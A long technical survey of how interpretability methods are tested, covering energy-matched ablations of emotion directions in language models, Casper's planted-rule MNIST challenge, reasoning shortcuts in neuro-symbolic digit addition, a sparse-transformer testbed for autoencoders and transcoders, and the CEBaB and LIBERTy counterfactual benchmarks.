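Random directions are a weak control because an activation often has a much larger component along a direction fitted to data than along a random one. Removing the fitted direction therefore disturbs the model more, regardless of what that direction represents. In Pythia-2.8b, whose activations have 2,560 coordinates, a random direction accounts on average for 0.04% of an activation's squared length. Tigges and colleagues' control removed almost nothing, so it is unclear how much of the 38-point drop came from the size of the disturbance.

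*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) has the same problem. Radwan wrote about 50 short passages for each of nine emotion categories, averaged a model's activations within each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. Removing this direction lowered sentiment accuracy by 5.5 to 37.2 points in three models, while removing random directions of equal length lowered it by at most 0.88 points. But matching the lengths controls for nothing, because Radwan's formula removes the activation's component along the direction, and that component doesn't depend on the direction's length. Radwan also measured accuracy with a separate classifier trained on the unmodified activations, so the drop shows what that classifier depended on, which may differ from what the model uses to answer.

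In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) designed a fairer comparison to test whether emotion directions matter when a model classifies sentiment. These directions had attracted attention that year. According to the commentary *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), Anthropic had found 171 representations of emotion concepts in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported that they influence the model's output. Khan and colleagues used two Qwen2.5 models, the smaller of which Hornischer and Leitgeb had tested.

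For each of eight emotions, from joy to disgust, Khan and colleagues took the average activation on texts with that emotion and subtracted the average for the other seven. The eight directions add up to zero, so they span a space of at most seven dimensions. Khan and colleagues compared removing this emotion space with removing random seven-dimensional spaces. They measured the size of each removal by its energy, the squared length of the change divided by the squared length of the original activation.

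Suppose an activation has a squared length of 100, with a component of 6 along an emotion direction and 2 along a random direction. The energy of a removal is the squared length of the removed part as a percentage of the activation's squared length, so it is 36% for the emotion component and 4% for the random one. If a model loses half a point of accuracy for every 1% of energy, regardless of direction, removing the emotion component lowers accuracy by 18 points and removing the random one lowers it by 2, even though emotion has nothing to do with the difference. A fair comparison removes only 2 of the 6 units along the emotion direction. Both removals then have an energy of 4% and lower accuracy by 2 points, so the apparent effect of emotion disappears.

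For each text, Khan and colleagues shrank the emotion removal until its energy matched that of the random removal. The table gives their results on tweets, with the matched comparison averaged over 50 random spaces.

| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of full emotion removal | 4.66% | 8.10% |
| Energy of random removal | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Accuracy lost, full emotion removal | 9.33 points | 9.67 points |
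| Accuracy lost, random removal | 0.78 points | 0.46 points |
| Extra loss from emotion removal, unmatched | 8.55 points | 9.21 points |
| Extra loss from emotion removal, matched | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |

Matching removed most of the gap. The remaining effect is fairly secure for the smaller model and borderline for the larger one, where two corrections for multiple comparisons give different results. On SST-2 the extra losses were only 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction. Khan and colleagues treat all these results as exploratory, partly because they had already inspected the 600 tweets in earlier work.

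The matched test is narrower than a full ablation because it removes only part of the emotion component. Energy grows with the square of the change, so reducing it from 4.66% to 0.77% means removing only about $\sqrt{0.77/4.66}\approx 41\%$ of the component. In the larger model, the figure is about 21%. Most of the emotion signal remains, and later layers may still be able to read it. The test therefore measures how sensitive the model is to a small disturbance in the emotion space, and a small effect does not show that the model could do without the space. An alternative is to remove the full emotion component and enlarge the random space until removing it changes the energy by the same amount. In the smaller model, which has 896 coordinates, that would take about 42 random dimensions.

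Khan and colleagues' analysis of neutral texts helps explain why fitted directions can carry so much energy. At the chosen layers, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variation among those texts, and it was also present in the emotion directions. In the smaller model, the difference between the positive and negative emotions initially had a cosine of 0.08 with the direction that separates positive from negative tweets. After they removed the component, the cosine was 0.72.

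Cleaning the directions also made a large difference to steering, which meant adding each direction to the activations at a strength of 5% of the activation's length. On SST-2, the uncleaned direction changed the smaller model's preference between "positive" and "negative" by 0.10 on a logarithmic scale, less than the 0.22 from the most effective of 50 random directions. The cleaned direction changed it by 0.80. On tweets, all eight cleaned emotion directions shifted the preference the expected way, with joy raising the preference for "positive" and sadness lowering it.

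Khan and colleagues say that this shows "behavioral sensitivity" but not that the model normally relies on these directions. Radwan could not steer Qwen models with the sentiment direction, even though removing it from Qwen3-8B reduced the separate classifier's performance to chance.

### A few neurons that dominate emotional expression

A direction may involve thousands of neurons and still depend mostly on a few, like the two to four per layer that dominated the emotion score in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*. The researchers worked with Llama-3.2-3B and ranked its neurons by their contribution to an emotion direction $v$:

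$$c_j=g_j\,(w_j\cdot v)$$

where $g_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream.

Part of the result follows from this formula. The score is the length of the residual stream's component along $v$, added up over layers, so zeroing a neuron directly lowers its own layer's score by $c_j$. The top-ranked neurons were therefore bound to matter most, and random neurons little. The experiment did show how steeply the contributions fall off. Even so, two to four neurons in each of the model's 28 layers makes 56 to 112 in total, far more than a single emotion neuron.

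The text that the model wrote provides better evidence. For each emotion, the researchers chose a set of high-ranking neurons and attention heads and shifted their activations by the amount that the emotion normally shifts them. The model was not told to be emotional, but 99.65% of its replies expressed the intended emotion, compared with 91.22% when the researchers steered along a direction in the residual stream. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons and heads can steer emotion together, and because the shifts were of typical size, it avoids some of the problems with extreme values. The sets for different emotions shared few neurons (an average overlap of about 0.06) but many more attention heads (about 0.45).

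Steering Qwen2.5-7B along emotion directions worked more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. When told to express each emotion, the same model did so in 84% to 96% of replies, so the steering failure does not mean that it cannot produce the negative ones. The researchers suspect that safety training made it resist negative steering.

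### Why tests of one neuron are weak evidence either way

A short calculation shows how much a test on a few neurons can reveal about a concept that is spread over many. Suppose that going from a negative text to a positive one moves the activation a distance $\delta$ along a direction $d$ of length 1, and that the model reads sentiment along the same direction. Coordinate $i$ then moves by $\delta d_i$ and contributes $\delta d_i^2$ to the total. A set $K$ of coordinates contributes the fraction

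$$q=\sum_{i\in K}d_i^2$$

Ablating the set removes only the fraction $q$ of the sentiment signal. Producing the whole signal through these coordinates alone requires moving them $1/q$ times as far as sentiment normally moves them. If the direction is spread evenly over 896 coordinates, five of them have $q=5/896$, or about 0.6%, so ablating them would change almost nothing, and steering with them would take changes about 180 times the normal size. Real directions are less even. If the five largest coordinates held a fifth of the total, ablating them would remove 20% of the signal, and steering with them would take changes five times the normal size.

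So even if ablating one neuron has no effect, the neuron may be a small part of a direction on which the model relies heavily. Steering with one neuron can also work when the neuron is only a small part of the direction, if the experimenter changes its activation enough. Hornischer and Leitgeb held five coordinates at 20 times their means to make a film review less favourable, and a small $q$ may be why they needed such an extreme value. A high score on an observational test doesn't show that $q$ is large either, because a coordinate with a tiny $q$ can separate positive from negative texts perfectly if little else affects it.

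Testing sets of neurons of different sizes is more informative than testing one neuron or one fixed percentage. Lee and colleagues found that the effect of masking emotion neurons depended on which layers and how large a share they masked. To test whether a handful of neurons carry sentiment, a researcher could ablate the top one, two, four and so on, measure the accuracy of the model's own answers each time, and compare every step with a random set whose removal has the same energy. If accuracy falls early and then levels off near chance, the handful carries most of the sentiment information the model uses. A slow, steady decline would point to a direction spread over many neurons.

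## Digit tasks in which the correct explanation is known in advance

Nobody knows how GPT-2 or Qwen organises sentiment internally, so an explanation of it cannot be checked against a known answer. An experimenter can create a known answer by choosing the rule that a network has to learn. In an ordinary digit classifier, the correct explanation is known only for the ten output neurons, which almost any method can find. The two experiments below also use handwritten digits and have a known answer, but saying that the network learned to recognise which digit an image shows would be a wrong or unreliable explanation.

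### A secret rule for digit images

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made up a yes-or-no rule for MNIST images, trained a small convolutional network on it and challenged others to work out the rule from the network. The network classified 95.58% of test images correctly. As hints, Casper gave this figure and said that the labels were binary, that one sentence could describe the rule, and that a certain picture of a handwritten 1 might help. To win, entrants had to state the rule and explain how the network computed it.

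According to Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the digit challenge in about three months. They first used principal component analysis to plot the images by their activations in a layer of 200 neurons near the output. The points formed a V, with images the network answered "no" to near the corner and those it answered "yes" to further out along either arm, so the network seemed to use two separate criteria for "yes".

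To find out what the arms meant, they generated, for each neuron, an image that strongly activated it. Many of these images looked like a 1, and many others looked like a 1 with black and white swapped. They then put the hint picture on the map, where it was the outermost point of one arm. The outermost training image on the other arm was a 0, which didn't help them interpret that arm. But when they swapped black and white in the hint picture and ran it through the network, it lined up with the second arm.

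After some trial and error they arrived at a score for each image. If $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the image and $c_i$ its brightness in the hint picture, both from 0 to 1, the score is

$$S=\sum_i x_i\left(c_i-\tfrac12\right)$$

The value of $S$ rises when the image has ink where the 1 has ink, and falls when it has ink elsewhere. The network outputs "yes" if $S$ is very high or very low and "no" if it is in between. This description matched the network's output on 96.2% of images.

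Casper's actual rule used a distance, $D=\sum_i|x_i-c_i|$. Images at a small or large distance from the hint picture were a "yes", and those at a medium distance were a "no". The two rules look different but are nearly the same. If every pixel in the hint picture were fully black or fully white, then $|x_i-c_i|$ would equal $c_i+x_i(1-2c_i)$, and adding up the pixels gives

$$D=\sum_i c_i-2S$$

A high score is therefore a small distance. Only the grey pixels at the edges of the stroke make the match inexact.

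The network had learned how close an image is to the hint picture, and this closeness only partly matches the digit labels. About 17,000 of the 60,000 training images fall in the group closest to the hint picture, but fewer than 7,000 training images show a 1, so at least 10,000 images in the group show digits other than 1. Someone who scored these neurons against digit labels alone would probably have concluded, wrongly, that some of them represent the digit 1.

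### Checking the solution, and the part played by the hint

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn sorted the 200 neurons into 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect the inverted 1, and 121 that do nothing. If this sorting was right, ablating either group of detectors should affect only the images that group responds to.

The first ablation, which set the 31 neurons to zero, failed because it made the network answer "yes" to almost everything. These neurons normally sit below zero when their pattern is absent, so raising them to zero had the same effect on the next layer as a detection. The second ablation instead set each neuron to its lowest value in the dataset. On images closer to the inverted 1, ablating the 31 neurons cut agreement with the original answers to about 50%, while ablating the 48 changed almost nothing. On images closer to the 1, the results were reversed. Each group acts as a control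 for the other, so this is good evidence that the network uses both in the way the explanation claims.

The last test, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with those from other images that the explanation treats as equivalent. For an image far from the 1, the 48 neurons could take their values from any other image far from the 1. For an image close to the 1, the values had to come from an image with nearly the same score. The idle neurons could take values from any image. With all these swaps made at once, 93% to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same, leaving about 6% of its behaviour unexplained. If the answers had become random, about half would have stayed the same.

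The explanation is well supported, but the challenge is weaker evidence that such methods could find a rule without a hint. The hint picture was $c$ itself, the main component of the rule. Casper is confident that the pair would have succeeded without it, and the artificial images had already shown them something like a 1. But Casper also regrets the hint, because it allowed another person to find the rule just by trying inputs, without looking inside the network. Human judgement also mattered at nearly every step. Software drew the map and the artificial images, but people noticed the V, recognised a 1 in the blurry shapes, thought of inverting the picture and guessed the formula. Several others who tried one or both of Casper's challenges got stuck.

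### Learning digits from their sums

Digit identity can also fail as an explanation even when the task involves digits. Suppose a neural network reads two digit images and an ordinary program adds the two values. If training checks only whether the total is right, the network may learn to misread the digits in ways that cancel out.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, say that a system takes a reasoning shortcut when it reaches correct answers using wrong concepts. In their example, a self-driving car mistakes pedestrians for red lights. The mistake goes unnoticed because the car stops for both, but if the same system is reused in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, it could drive into pedestrians.

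A small digit version comes from Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*. It uses only the digits 0 to 4 and four training sums: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. Let $f(d)$ be the value that the network gives to images of the digit $d$. The sums require

$$2f(0)=0,\quad f(0)+f(1)=1,\quad f(2)+f(3)=5,\quad f(2)+f(4)=6$$

The first two equations force $f(0)=0$ and $f(1)=1$. If $f(2)=a$, the other two give $f(3)=5-a$ and $f(4)=6-a$. Since no value can exceed 4, $a$ can be 2, 3 or 4.

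| Image shows | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shortcut with $a=3$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut with $a=4$ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

All three readings give the right answer for every training sum, so training on these sums doesn't favor the correct one. The two shortcuts fail only on new sums, such as 2+2, for which they give 6 and 8.

Shortcuts also create a problem for interventions. Suppose the network has learned the reading with $a=3$. Its output neuron for "3" is then high on images of 2s and 4s and low on images of 3s, so it does not represent the digit 3. Forcing the neuron high would still seem to confirm that it does, because the program would add 3 to the total. The intervention tests only what the later calculation does with the neuron. An observational test against the true digits would expose the mistake.

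### How rsbench measures shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues built rsbench, a collection of tasks and tools for studying this problem. It scores a model's final answers and its concepts separately, and it tabulates which concept the model reports for each true one. It also measures concept collapse, which is

$$1-\frac{p}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of possible concepts and $p$ is the number that the model ever reports. Both shortcuts in the table use only four of the five values, so their collapse is 0.2. They get every training sum right but read only two of the five digits correctly.

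Another addition task uses training pairs that contain only even or only odd digits. On this task, the system DeepProbLog scored 0.94 for sums and 0.06 for digits, where 1 is perfect. Its collapse was 0.61. A model trained with 100 additional labels for the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9 scored 0.89 for sums and 0.44 for digits.

Measuring collapse does not reveal every shortcut. In one task, four images each show a 0 or a 1, and the model predicts whether the number of 1s is odd. A model that mistakes 0 for 1 and 1 for 0 at two of the four positions still always gets the right answer. DeepProbLog gave the right answer 99% of the time but identified only 51% of the digits correctly, and its collapse was 0.01.

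The suite also tests ordinary networks, which predict the sum directly from the images and have no digit outputs to check. Bortolotti and colleagues look for digits in these networks with TCAV. This method finds a direction in a layer's activations that separates images with a concept from images without it, then checks whether moving along that direction would raise the network's output. An ordinary network scored 0.07 for digits on the even-odd task. But Bortolotti and colleagues warn that TCAV can miss concepts a network has learned, so the low score may be partly due to TCAV itself.

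For many tasks, a tool called countrss can count the readings that fit the training answers before anyone trains a model. It automates the hand calculation with the equations above. A count above one means that shortcuts are possible.

### What removes a shortcut

According to Bortolotti and colleagues, the only general remedy is to label the concepts themselves, which is expensive. In the small addition task, labels for any one of the digits 2, 3 and 4 would be enough, because fixing the value of one also fixes the other two.

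More varied sums can also rule out incorrect readings of the digits. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) points out that this happens if the training data contain every pair of digits and the same network reads each image separately. If $f(c)$ is the value the network assigns to digit $c$, a pair of identical digits requires $f(c)+f(c)=2c$, so every digit must get its correct value. If the network instead reads the pair as a whole, it could report 1 and 3 for an image of 3 and 1, and the paper's formula gives more than $10^{78}$ readings that fit all the sums.

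Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained networks on unrestricted sums ten times and found no shortcuts. With products instead of sums, Xu found 94 cases of a right answer from wrong digits, all where the product was zero. This is expected, because a product of zero shows only that at least one digit is 0. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of zero, all the shortcuts shifted to 7. Some of the 94 cases were probably ordinary misreadings that happened not to change the answer. Random errors at the networks' usual rates would have produced 6.2 such cases per run, and Xu observed 9.4.

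Training may not find the correct reading even when no other reading fits the data. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) added sums to the small task and measured how many digits several systems read correctly. Adding 0+2=2 rules out both shortcuts. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| System | Four sums | With 0+2=2 | With 0+3=3 and 0+4=4 as well |
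|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Shortcuts can't fully explain the low scores that Takemura and Inoue attribute to them. Any network that gets all the training sums right must read 0 and 1 correctly, and those digits make up about 41% of the test images that show 0 to 4, so either shortcut would give the 41.1% score. A network that answered "0" every time would get 19.1%, and 0.2% is far worse than guessing. The systems in the bottom three rows probably failed to learn the sums at all, so the table is better evidence about NeurASP and the new method than about the others.

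Another remedy is to make the system redraw each image from the value it reported. This should help in the small task because both shortcuts give two different digits the same value, and the system can't redraw both a 2 and a 4 correctly from the same "3". It would not help with the swapped 0s and 1s, because every digit still has its own value. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) instead compares images with prototypes built from labelled examples. It reports zero collapse for all its models on the even-odd task, although the swapped digits show that zero collapse alone doesn't mean the digits are right.

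Marconato and colleagues try to reveal the shortcuts without removing them. They train several networks on the same sums and reward each one for reading the digits differently from the others. If the three readings in the small task were equally common, the networks would agree on every 0 and 1 but would read an image of a 2 as 2, 3 or 4 equally often. A user would then know which digits to distrust without any digit labels.

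### The dispute over planted answers

Casper also criticizes tasks like these, and calls both 2023 challenges "completely toy". Casper thinks that interpretability researchers too often choose models and tasks that suit their methods, and that this is one reason the field has produced few tools that engineers can use. The challenges were an attempt to avoid this, since the solvers did not choose the task. Still, people could guess that a network was comparing images with a template. A method that relies on experts having the right idea may not scale to large language models, because nobody can guess most of what they do.

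Real networks may also be organised differently from the rules that people plant. Casper's second challenge used a one-layer transformer trained to sort pairs of numbers into two classes, which were defined by a contrived formula with square roots and remainders. It classified 97.27% of unseen pairs correctly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how it worked but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the formula from it, and Casper accepted their solution "with an asterisk". The network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby training examples.

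This is a serious problem for planted answers in general, because an experimenter knows the rule behind the labels but not necessarily the mechanism the network learned. A method that produced Casper's formula would have matched the planted answer but described the network incorrectly. The experimenter therefore also has to test whether the network uses the planted rule, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did with their swaps in the first challenge.

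In a reply to Casper's post, one reader defended toy problems because they are accessible, take few resources, and let researchers study one difficulty at a time. Researchers can discard the methods that later fail to scale. A more important defence is that it is hard to show that a method is wrong without a known answer. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, complain that the field has no standard way to audit its experiments, and cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions on the same question. On the small addition task, anyone can look at the digits and see whether an explanation has mistaken a 2 for a 3.

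The two positions can be reconciled. If a method can't find a simple rule that a network of 200 neurons has demonstrably learned, there is little reason to trust that method on a model with millions. Success on such a task is much weaker evidence, for the reasons the critics give, so planted tests are most useful for ruling methods out.

Casper next planted known answers in more realistic networks. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes a competition built on trojans, hidden triggers that make an image classifier give a chosen wrong answer. Entrants had to produce pictures to help people identify 12 known trojans, or find four secret ones by any means. The best existing method let people pick the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These networks classify ordinary photographs, which partly answers the objection that such tests rely on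 toy problems, but experimenters still insert the trojans, which may be unlike the concepts a network develops by itself.

### Known units in a model trained on stories

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) tried to get known units without planting a rule. They trained a small five-layer language model on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but for any token it keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight vectors, one from each active neuron, and researchers can see which neurons these are.

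Korznikov and colleagues hoped that this restriction would make each neuron specialise. To test this, they gave GPT-4o-mini the text that most strongly activated each of 100 random neurons and had it describe each neuron. GPT-4o-mini then used each description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. One neuron responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

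For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give the word "eat" 95% of its original probability when all the others were zeroed. Zeroing only these 11 cut the probability to a fifth. In 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer met the same 95% standard. Forcing a neuron for hunger to a strongly negative value also made "eat" much less likely, but this is weaker evidence because the neuron can't go below zero in normal operation.

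Because the true units were known, Korznikov and colleagues could test how well two popular methods recovered the vectors of one layer. A sparse autoencoder uses only the layer's output, while a transcoder learns to predict the output from the layer's input. Both had the correct number of units, with the correct number active at once. For each true neuron vector, the researchers found the closest learned vector and measured the cosine between them. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. With 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions, the closest match would average about 0.24, so both methods recovered some of the true structure, but neither came close to recovering all of it.

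The autoencoder reproduced the layer's output with an error of only about 4%, but largely with the wrong vectors. It could have found the right ones, because the output was a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list. In an ordinary model, where nobody knows the true units, a researcher could easily have taken the low error as a sign of success.

This partly answers the critics. The model learned its features from text and nobody chose them in advance, so the test covers more than a rule a person could write in one sentence. But it is a tiny model of children's stories, as Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge. They also built it to fit the assumption behind sparse autoencoders and transcoders that only a few specialised units are active at a time. The transcoder kept its lead when they changed how many units it could use and how it selected them, but every version still relied on the assumption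 of few active units. If large models are organised differently, the ranking may not hold for them.

A second experiment partly addresses this concern. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons, all free to be active at once, to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. A typical neuron in the smaller layer combined about 150 of the original ones. One of them mixed body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. Because researchers know which original neurons each one combines, they could use these neurons to test methods on polysemantic units. But these neurons are mixed because the small layer copied a sparse one, and it is uncertain whether mixed neurons in ordinary language models arise in the same way.

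The testbed's design fixes which neurons are active and what vector each one adds, but not what the neurons mean. Labels such as "loud noises" come from people or another language model reading examples, and they can be wrong. The testbed can therefore show that a method found the wrong vector, but not that it gave a neuron the wrong name. Testing names requires inputs with controlled concepts, such as reviews that people have edited to change one opinion.

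## Restaurant reviews edited to change one concept at a time

*CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022) introduced a collection of restaurant reviews, edited to change one concept at a time, for testing explanations of sentiment classifiers. The classifiers predict a review's star rating. An explanation has to predict how the predicted rating would change if the reviewer had held a different opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise. Nobody knows how these classifiers work inside, whereas the experimenter partly does in the planted digit tasks. Explanations can still be checked by running the edited review through the classifier and seeing how its prediction changes.

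### How people edited the reviews

The collection began with 2,299 reviews from the restaurant site OpenTable. Paid workers received a review and a goal, such as making the opinion of the service negative, and changed only what the goal required. Sometimes the goal was to hide an opinion, so that a reader could no longer tell what the reviewer thought of the service. With the edits, the collection has 15,089 texts.

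Five workers then labelled each text's opinion of every aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. A label counted if at least three of the five agreed. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended one.

An edit pair is two versions of the same review whose labels differ for only one aspect. Changing the label for food from negative to positive raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average. The average increase was 0.98 stars for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise.

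### The effect of a concept on a prediction

For a classifier, Abraham and colleagues define the effect of an edit as the difference between two outputs:

$$\text{effect}=N(x')-N(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original review, $x'$ is the edited one, and $N$ gives the classifier's probabilities for one to five stars. An explanation method is given $x$ but not $x'$ and estimates the effect. Its error is the distance between its estimate and the true effect.

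Suppose a review complains about the soup and praises the waiter, and a worker edits it to praise both. One simple method looks up a different review that praises both and uses it in place of the edit. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.4 |
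| Edited review | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| True effect | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Looked-up review | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Method's estimate | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +1.3 |

The method underestimates the effect by 0.7 stars. Abraham and colleagues measure the error on the five probabilities in three ways. The ordinary (L2) distance between the two lists of changes is 0.37. The cosine distance, which compares only direction, is 0.09. The difference in length, which ignores direction, is 0.25. A method that always predicted no change would have an L2 distance of 0.80 here, the length of the true effect.

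### Methods that look inside the classifier, and one that doesn't

The look-up method is the benchmark's simple baseline. It uses a separate classifier to label the four aspects of each review, then picks a review with the desired combination. Abraham and colleagues compared it with six published methods:

- CONEXP subtracts the classifier's average output on all reviews with bad service from its average on all reviews with good service.
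- S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label.
- TCAV, which Bortolotti and colleagues used on digits, measures how strongly the output responds to movement along a concept's direction.
- ConceptSHAP also uses concept directions, and divides the prediction among the concepts.
- INLP erases a concept. It trains a linear classifier to read the aspect from the activations, removes the direction that this classifier used, and repeats the process ten times. The estimate is the resulting change in the output.
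- CausaLM also erases the concept, but does so by retraining the language model until the aspect is hard to read from it.

The table gives the errors for BERT, a language model that Abraham and colleagues trained further to predict star ratings. Lower is better.

| Method | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up baseline | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
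| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

S-Learner beat the baseline by 0.07 on L2 distance. INLP beat it by 0.02 on cosine distance, which is within the variation between training runs, and no method beat it on length. For three other classifiers, S-Learner beat the baseline by 0.05 to 0.13 on L2 distance, and no method beat it by more than 0.02 on cosine distance or length.

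L2 distance favours estimates near zero, which makes S-Learner's lead on this measure less impressive. The error of such an estimate can't be much larger than the effect itself, whereas a looked-up review differs from the original in many accidental ways that add to the error. On the classifier built from GPT-2, TCAV beat the baseline on L2 distance (0.68 against 0.72) even though its cosine distance was 1.00, no better than a random guess.

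TCAV's poor result is weak evidence against concept directions in general. Abraham and colleagues fitted each direction to separate reviews that express an opinion of an aspect, such as food, from reviews that don't. The direction may therefore track whether a review discusses the food, but a rating depends on whether the reviewer liked it. Their version of TCAV also doesn't use the desired label, so it gives the same estimate whether the edit reverses the opinion or hides it.

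Erasing has a related limit, since it can imitate hiding an opinion but not reversing one. Hiding a bad opinion of the food raised BERT's predicted rating by an average of 1.00 star, while reversing it raised the rating by an average of 1.90. This may partly explain why INLP matched the baseline on direction but did much worse on length.

### When good food comes with good service

A plain positive-or-negative test can't show which opinion a method has detected. People who enjoy the food often like the service too, so the food and service labels tend to agree. Suppose that half of all reviews praise the food, half praise the service, and the two opinions match in 80% of reviews. A neuron that responds only to bad service would then flag 80% of the reviews that criticize the food. But its activation would stay the same between two versions of a review that differ only in their opinion of the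 food, which would show that it doesn't respond to food.

Correlation also distorts estimates of effects. Imagine a classifier that ignores service completely and gives two extra stars for good food. Among reviews with good service, 80% also have good food, compared with 20% of those with bad service. CONEXP would therefore credit service with

$$2\times(0.8-0.2)=1.2\ \text{stars}$$

when the true effect is zero. The look-up baseline avoids this error because it matches the other three aspects as well, which probably helps explain its better cosine distance. It can only match aspects that someone has labelled, though. If reviewers who complain about the service also tend to complain about the price, the looked-up review may differ in price too.

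Changing service from negative to positive raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.42 stars but the human rating by only 0.98. Perhaps BERT has learned the correlation between concepts and treats good service as a sign that the reviewer liked other things. A faithful explanation should still give the 1.42-star effect, because it is meant to describe the classifier, including its mistakes.

### What else an edit can change

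Some edits changed much more than one opinion. Abraham and colleagues print a random sample, which includes a pair of texts on ambiance. One was supposed to express a negative opinion of the ambiance, and reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The other was supposed to hide that opinion, but only replaces "hated" with "loved". The benchmark counts this as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown. Such changes raise human ratings by 0.91 stars on average, but here the rating rose from one star to five.

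The collection has two separate edits for 176 combinations of review and goal. In most of these pairs, the two majority ratings differ by at most one star. Abraham and colleagues conclude that editing adds some noise but has no major impact. Their conclusion is fair for food, but a one-star disagreement is larger than the average effect of the restaurant's noise level (0.72 stars). Using one edit in each pair to predict the effect measured with the other could also show how low an error is achievable.

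### Explanations that learn from edits or write new ones

Later methods did much better by using edits. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to imitate the classifier. This proxy takes the original review and a marker for the desired change, and learns to give the output that the classifier gives for the edited review. When trained on human edits, it reduced the L2 distance for BERT to 0.45, from 0.74 for the best earlier method. The distance was 0.63 when looked-up reviews replaced the human edits.

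Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to write the edit, then ran the edited review through the classifier (*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*). Averaged over five classifiers and the three measures, the error was 0.30, compared with 0.58 for the look-up baseline. Averaging over ten looked-up reviews lowered the baseline's error to 0.49, as one would expect if much of that error came from accidental differences between reviews.

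Both results use human edits as the standard, so a method can do well partly by learning how workers tend to edit, for instance by replacing one adjective and leaving the rest. The gap between Wu and colleagues' two versions may reflect this, especially as some of the same workers wrote edits for both the training and the test sets. Gat and colleagues found similar patterns on a second benchmark, about people's positions on political topics, but GPT-4 wrote the reference edits there, and it is not surprising that one language model's edits resemble another's.

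### A benchmark that reversed the ranking

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the human edits with texts generated by a process they controlled. They specified which concepts influence which. In their job application data, for example, gender influences education and work experience, which in turn influence the applicant's quality. A program draws a value for every concept, and GPT-4o writes a personal statement that expresses those values, following a template and a short description of the author. To change one concept, the program recalculates every concept that depends on it, and GPT-4o rewrites the statement using the same template and author description. Two other datasets cover descriptions of symptoms and interviews about violence against nurses.

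Both papers average the same three distances, so their errors are roughly comparable:

| Method | Gat and colleagues, restaurant reviews | Toker and colleagues, three synthetic datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Edit written by a language model | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Look-up by predicted concept labels | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Look-up by similarity, using a network trained on the classifier's task | 0.66 | 0.34 |

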